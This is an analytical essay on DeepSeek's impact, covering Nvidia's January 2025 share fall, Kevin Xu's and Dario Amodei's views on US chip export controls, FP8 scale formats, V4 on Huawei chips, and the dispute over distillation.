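Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January 2025. The company lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in American corporate history, according to the Financial Times, as cited in The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. Xu put the loss across the stock market at $1 trillion. Cloud software companies held up, which he attributed to investors expecting more AI applications and less AI infrastructure.

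When Nvidia's shares fell, R1 had been out for a week and V3's training cost had been public for a month. Xu dismissed theories that DeepSeek had timed R1 to upstage President Trump's inauguration on 20 January, or that High-Flyer had bet against Nvidia's shares. He told ChinaTalk that a company looking for publicity in the West would not have released V3 the day after Christmas, or R1 on a day when everyone was watching Trump. In Interconnected, he pointed to the new year holiday, about a week after R1's release, as a deadline that mattered more to Chinese engineers.

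The holiday explains the release date well, but not the delay before the crash. Xu explained the delay by saying that the Stargate announcement had drawn attention to R1, but his only evidence was the order of events. His explanation is still plausible, because the cost figure was already a month old and something had to make it news.

In his February letter to investors, Xu blamed the fall on high share prices. He worried that most things in the American market were "priced to perfection", so that the smallest disappointment could cause a fall, and gave DeepSeek as an example. By this reasoning, Nvidia's shares were vulnerable before R1 appeared, whether or not R1 seriously threatened the company. The letter did not predict that the shares would recover.

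### The "headfake" verdict

By late August, AI stocks had recovered, with Nvidia leading again. In Interconnected, Xu called the January crash a "headfake", a sports term for a feint. He listed four beliefs behind the panic and judged two correct.

| What investors concluded in January | Xu's verdict in August |
|---|---|
| Chinese labs are good at building AI models | Real |
| Open models can compete with closed ones at the frontier | Real |
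| Nvidia is finished because DeepSeek was so cheap to train | "Not so much" |
| Heavy spending on AI infrastructure will stop | "Not so much" |

The belief about Chinese labs has held up best. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged DeepSeek's V4, released in 2026, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. The gap varied a lot between tests. V4 Pro solved 74% of the tasks in a public software benchmark, against 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but on a test the center had built itself, the scores were 44% and 78%.

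An eight-month lag is hard to reconcile with Xu's claim that open models compete "at the frontier", if that means matching the best closed models. But they do compete for customers. Kimi K2.6 came third of twenty models for accuracy in Spörer's financial test, behind two Claude models and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that for many uses the practical benefits of openness can outweigh a small difference in performance. Xu's claim is right if it means that open models compete for customers, which is also what his argument about closed labs' prices requires.

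Xu's case that Nvidia was not finished rested mostly on the recovery in AI shares, which shows that investors had changed their minds but not necessarily that they had been wrong. A better argument at the time was that reasoning models would increase the demand for chips. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter to produce a token, or about 74 billion for R1. If R1 writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning where an ordinary model would give a 500-token answer, it needs about twenty times as much computation.

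At 10,000 tokens each, some 4.5 billion answers would take as much computation as V3's pre-training. A widely used model could reach that number fairly quickly, so a cheap training run does not imply a small market for chips. At DeepSeek's prices, 10,000 tokens cost about two cents, which would encourage people to use more of them. The world would therefore need more computing power, but Nvidia would not necessarily supply it. Xu thought DeepSeek's later work with Chinese chipmakers threatened Nvidia more than R1 had.

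The belief that spending would stop was wrong for 2025. On the day of the crash, President Trump had expected a similar change and welcomed the idea that American companies could spend less for the same result. By the middle of the year, the investment firm Coatue expected six large American companies to spend $365 billion on data centres in 2025. Xu suspected that much of this was redundant, because closed labs were each building what they might have shared. He predicted that the spending would continue without calling it wise, and investors who doubted the returns in January may still have had a point.

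Xu reached his verdict seven months after the crash, when the shares had already recovered and the spending had continued, so it explains the panic well but shouldn't count as a forecast. DeepSeek's plans have since supported his verdict. The lab had made investors doubt the need for so many chips, but it now intends to build a much larger data centre.

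## Computing power, export controls and Chinese chips, 2025 to 2026

Xu disagreed with the many commentators who in early 2025 took DeepSeek's success as proof that American export controls had failed. He told ChinaTalk that the controls "have worked reasonably well" and that Chinese labs would have gone much further without them. He was more worried about software. By August 2025 he was arguing that DeepSeek had begun to shape the design of Chinese chips.

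### Whether the controls worked

Xu thought critics of the export controls were confusing tactics with strategy. The strategy was "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's phrase for guarding a few important technologies very closely. The controls were a tactic for carrying it out, and in his view a tactic can work whatever one thinks of the strategy.

Xu had some evidence that the controls hurt. Shortly before the new year holiday, Liang met China's premier, Li Qiang. Xu said the most reliable leak from the meeting was that Liang had asked for more chips and complained about the controls. A lab head has reason to exaggerate to a premier, though. Schneider pointed out that China had plenty of chips, some of them held by local governments, so poor distribution may have caused part of the shortage.

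Slowing Chinese labs down is also a low standard for success. The Diplomat's *DeepSeek Reflects Both the Success and Failure of US Tech Containment* (2025) draws a distinction similar to Xu's but reaches the less comforting conclusion that controls can succeed and still miss their strategic goal.

Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argued in *Whack-a-Chip*, a month before V3, that better software defeats any rule based on hardware thresholds. Their main case was Hunyuan-Large, an open mixture-of-experts model that Tencent said it had trained on H20s, which US rules still allowed. They found from the training code that Tencent had used 16-bit arithmetic, split the model's parameters among many chips, and let the chips read one another's memory directly. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) applied a similar argument to DeepSeek and added that the controls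 might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to be efficient.

Tencent's model shows that a lab can train a good model on permitted chips, though the restriction may still have held the lab back. Gupta and colleagues put the H20's performance at three-quarters of the H100's. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) put the H20's computational performance at 6.7 times lower than the H100's, and argued that DeepSeek would have had to train on H20s if the US government had acted faster.

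V3's training figures give a rough idea of how much that would have mattered. DeepSeek got about a sixth of peak performance out of each H800, which computes as fast as an H100. By RAND's ratio, an H20 running at its full peak would deliver slightly less than DeepSeek got from each H800. If H20s ran at a third of their peak, training V3 would have taken about 9 million GPU-hours instead of 2.8 million. Xu's "reasonably well" seems about right, since DeepSeek could probably have afforded this, though training would have taken longer or needed a much larger cluster.

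### Amodei's case for tighter controls

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wanted to go further. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he argued that V3 was an ordinary step in a long fall in costs. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality fell about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before V3, and he judged that V3's lower quality accounted for another halving of the cost. On that trend, a model like V3 would cost an eighth as much as Sonnet. Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's", so he considered V3, at $5.6 million, "on-trend at best".

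The factor of two is Amodei's own judgement of a competitor's model, and he did not publish Sonnet's exact cost. But the argument doesn't depend much on precise figures. If Sonnet cost $30 million, that was only about five times the cost of V3.

Amodei thought falling costs would not reduce demand for chips, because labs would spend the savings on better models. He expected that building AI that surpasses nearly all humans at nearly everything would take millions of chips and would probably happen in 2026 or 2027. He wrote that the export controls were meant to keep China from getting millions of chips, and that its getting a few tens of thousands did not show the controls had failed. He argued that a country could hide $1 billion of trade in chips but would find it much harder to hide $100 billion. He saw the reported mix of DeepSeek's chips as a sign that the rules were adapting. DeepSeek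 probably bought its H800s before they were banned, it could still buy H20s legally, and any H100s must have been smuggled. He wanted the government to ban the H20 as well.

Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so Amodei had a commercial interest in these rules. He and Xu agreed that controls slow Chinese labs, but Xu was less sure of their purpose. Xu suggested treating military uses of AI differently from business and medical ones, since nobody would care which political system had produced a cure for cancer. A rule about chips would probably struggle to make that distinction, because the same chip can serve all three uses.

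### The software below CUDA

Xu told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's ability to program Nvidia's chips at a level below CUDA was what "should really concern people". He argued that developers would avoid Huawei's Ascend chips even if the hardware were better, because they depend on CUDA. He called CUDA's dominance "sort of the American moat". Engineers with DeepSeek's skills could help Huawei build a competitive alternative. Gupta and colleagues, who thought the export controls futile, had also named software for Chinese chips as China's biggest hurdle.

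Programmers usually write for Nvidia's chips in CUDA, and Nvidia's compiler translates the code into PTX, a language much closer to the chip's own instructions. Engineers who want finer control can write PTX directly. Xu cited the R1 paper for DeepSeek's use of PTX, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* had described it a month earlier. DeepSeek's engineers wrote custom PTX instructions for the code that moves data between chips. They also tuned the size of each transfer so that the code used less of the chip's cache and interfered less with other calculations.

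PTX works only on Nvidia chips, so DeepSeek's PTX code won't run on Huawei's and, if anything, tied the company more closely to Nvidia. Only the engineers' skill could carry over, and even that may need adapting, because Nvidia's chips run many threads in parallel while Huawei's apply each instruction to a row of data at once.

Better evidence supports Xu's wider point that software was holding Huawei back. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper by a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes further training of DeepSeek's V4-Pro on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. With the publicly available software, the chips did useful arithmetic at 11.67% of their theoretical peak. The team nearly tripled this to 34.22% on the same hardware by rearranging how the chips shared the work and rewriting the slowest routines.

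One of the worst bottlenecks was V4's sparse attention, which saves work by using only selected parts of the earlier text. It took about a quarter of the computing time, mostly because the chips' arithmetic units sat idle while scattered data was fetched. The method's intended savings were evidently hard to achieve on these chips.

The final figure is roughly what DeepSeek achieved with V3, if one measures V3 against the H800's 16-bit peak. It shows how well the software used the chip rather than how fast the chip is. The people who closed the gap also worked at a Shenzhen institute, so Huawei needed a model with open weights for this but not DeepSeek's own engineers.

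DeepSeek has also moved away from writing everything in CUDA. In its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it described replacing most of the model's small operations with routines written in TileLang, a higher-level programming language. This probably threatens CUDA more than its use of PTX did, since a compiler can in principle translate TileLang code for several makes of chip. DeepSeek still uses CUDA, however. It checked its TileLang routines against hand-written CUDA, and although it tested a new method of overlapping communication and computation on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, the version it described releasing was for CUDA.

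### V3.1 and the "real DeepSeek moment"

In August 2025 DeepSeek released V3.1 and said its number format, "UE8M0 FP8", was designed for Chinese chips that would come out soon. Shares in the Chinese chip designer Cambricon rose 20% in a day. In Interconnected, Xu called this the "real DeepSeek moment", in contrast to January's "headfake". Chinese chipmakers had been trying to match Nvidia's latest product, and he thought they would now have the clearer and easier target of running DeepSeek's latest model well.

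UE8M0 is a format for a scale factor, a number shared by a block of FP8 values. The name means that it has no sign, eight bits for the exponent and none for the mantissa (the digits of the number), so it can only represent powers of two. The values in the block have their own format, which in V3 was E4M3. That format has one sign bit, four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, and its maximum value is 448.

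Suppose a block contains the four numbers in the table. The largest is 1,000, so the software has to divide them all by at least 2.23 to make them fit. An ordinary scale factor could be 2.23, while a UE8M0 factor has to be rounded up to 4. The software then rounds each result to the nearest number that E4M3 can hold, and multiplies by the scale factor to approximately recover the original.

| Original | Stored, with a scale of 4 | Recovered | Stored, with a scale of 2.23 | Recovered |
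|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 256 | 1,024 | 448 | 1,000 |
| 300 | 72 | 288 | 128 | 285.7 |
| −52 | −13 | −52 | −24 | −53.6 |
| 7 | 1.75 | 7 | 3.25 | 7.25 |

The power-of-two scale gives a larger error on the first number and smaller errors on the other three. With either scale, the errors come from E4M3's three mantissa bits. The main drawback of UE8M0 is that it can leave the top of the range unused, so very small numbers round to zero slightly sooner.

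Xu was therefore wrong that the format trades away "quite a lot of precision". He mentioned that the format was for the scale factor, but described the loss as if it applied to the numbers themselves. He also overstated the memory saving. An 8-bit scale factor in place of a 32-bit one saves about 2% of the memory for a block of 128 numbers, or 8% for a block of 32. Most of the saving comes from FP8 itself, which V3 already used, along with power-of-two scale factors in a few places. The format is more useful for simplifying a chip's circuits, because the chip can multiply by a power of two just by adding to the exponent.

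It is also doubtful that DeepSeek was leading the chipmakers. Chips about to come out must have been designed well before, so DeepSeek may have been fitting its model to the chipmakers' plans. Or both may have been following the industry. Xu acknowledged that Nvidia's Blackwell chips already supported UE8M0. Readers of Interconnected pointed out that gpt-oss used a related four-bit format and that Chinese chipmakers had not yet mastered FP8.

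Xu warned that the bet "could fail spectacularly" if models trained this way fell behind. He also forecast that if SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, could produce in volume, its existing processes might be enough for a complete Chinese AI industry, including large training runs, sooner than most people expected.

### V4 on Huawei's chips

DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, suggests that the loss of precision was not a serious problem. During post-training, DeepSeek prepared the model to store its experts' parameters in a four-bit format, with each block of 32 numbers sharing a scale factor. DeepSeek found it could convert the parameters back to FP8 without further loss. V4 still became the strongest Chinese model that US government testers had examined.

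Whether Chinese chips can support large training runs is less clear. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend processors to train V4. But DeepSeek wrote in *DeepSeek-V4* that it had built the training software on V3's, which it wrote for Nvidia's chips. It also called the post-training machines a "GPU cluster", while it called Huawei's chips NPUs. DeepSeek probably used Nvidia's chips for much of the training, though it may have used Huawei's for some. AI Proem's *What DeepSeek V4 means for Huawei and Nvidia* warned against claiming that China could now train frontier models entirely on its own chips.

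The evidence is much stronger for inference, which means running a finished model for users. DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to V4, and Huawei announced support for it on the Ascend 950PR and 950DT within hours of its release. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), writing for SemiAnalysis, tested V4 on the 950DT and described the model as partly co-designed for inference on Huawei's chips.

V4's design should help any chip with limited memory or slow connections. When processing a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token that DeepSeek's previous model did, and 10% of the memory for earlier text. The first American controls had restricted the speed of the links between chips, and DeepSeek worked out how fast those links need to be. If *h* and *d* are the dimensions of an expert, sending it a token takes 3*h* bytes of communication, and processing the token takes 6*hd*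 operations. The ratio is 2*d*, or 6,144 operations per byte for V4-Pro. A link of one gigabyte per second can therefore keep up with about 6.1 trillion operations a second, and DeepSeek advised chipmakers that links faster than this would bring little benefit.

This advice is the best support for Xu's idea of a software-led roadmap, since DeepSeek was openly telling hardware companies what to build. Xu's July 2025 post *H20 and the Broken Export Control Debate* was subtitled "Guess what, Chinese tech companies hate Huawei too!" Yet before V4 came out, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's new chips so that they could offer the model, according to The Information. The price of the 950PR rose 20%.

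The problem was chip supply, which a number format can't increase even if it makes each chip more useful. Chow and Chen's *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* reported that DeepSeek said V4's capacity would be limited until large systems of 950PR chips shipped at scale in the second half of 2026. Huawei had not always relied on Chinese foundries. RAND noted that the Taiwanese company TSMC had made at least hundreds of thousands of restricted chip components for Huawei, in breach of the controls.

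These events also make it harder to separate tactics from strategy, as Xu does. The controls restricted Nvidia's sales, which gave Chinese companies a reason to make DeepSeek's models work on Huawei's chips, as AI Proem argued. The tactic slowed Chinese labs in 2025, but it may have helped create a rival chip industry, which is the opposite of what the strategy was meant to achieve.

### Whether efficiency erodes a lead in computing power

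Amodei argued that American labs could also use DeepSeek's methods for doing more with fewer chips, so those methods would not necessarily make the American advantage in chips matter less. He gave a hypothetical example in which a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. If a Chinese lab has $10 million and an American one $100 million, and both become ten times more efficient, their scores rise from 40% and 60% to 60% and 80%. The gap stays at 20 percentage points, but the Chinese lab now matches the American lab's earlier score.

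So efficiency doesn't remove the lead, though it may make the lead less valuable. A customer who needs only the 60% model no longer has to buy it from the leader, which was Xu's commercial argument for open models. The exchange of methods is also uneven, because DeepSeek publishes much of its engineering and closed American labs can adopt it without publishing theirs.

V4 followed the pattern that Amodei described, in which labs put their savings into larger models. By the usual rule of thumb, V4-Pro's pre-training took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, three times as many as V3's. Amodei also pointed out that DeepSeek and its American rivals all had many more chips than they used to train their best-known models, and that they used the rest for research and for larger models that were not yet ready.

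Amodei guessed that the major American labs had up to two or three times as many chips as DeepSeek was reported to have. If costs fall fourfold a year, a twofold to threefold advantage equals about six to ten months of progress, which fits his estimate that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. He expected the chip gap to grow greatly, but V4 was no further behind American models. US government testers estimated that it was eight months behind, and DeepSeek estimated three to six months on reasoning tests. These comparisons are rough, but either the chip gap grew less than Amodei expected or something else helped DeepSeek keep up.

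### The dispute over distillation

DeepSeek may have distilled American models. Soon after R1 came out, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of breaching OpenAI's terms of use by training on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

ChinaTalk quoted Howard Lutnick, President Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, as telling his confirmation hearing that the Chinese had "taken our IP". He then gave Meta's open models and Nvidia's chips as examples, so he may not have meant distillation. Amodei took no position on the reports of distillation and accepted DeepSeek's own account of its training.

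DeepSeek openly distills its own models. It trained more than ten specialist versions of V4, in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and then taught a single model to imitate them all. This method compares the probabilities that the specialists and the new model give to every possible next token, from a vocabulary of over 100,000. DeepSeek can access these probabilities for its own models, but a customer of a closed American model normally sees little more than its text output. The method in *DeepSeek-V4* is therefore not evidence that DeepSeek copied American models, but it does not rule out that DeepSeek also trained on their answers.

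If DeepSeek learned from American models in this way, tighter chip controls would address only part of the problem, because a lab needs relatively few chips to collect answers from someone else's model. American companies would have to stop this practice by restricting access to their own services.
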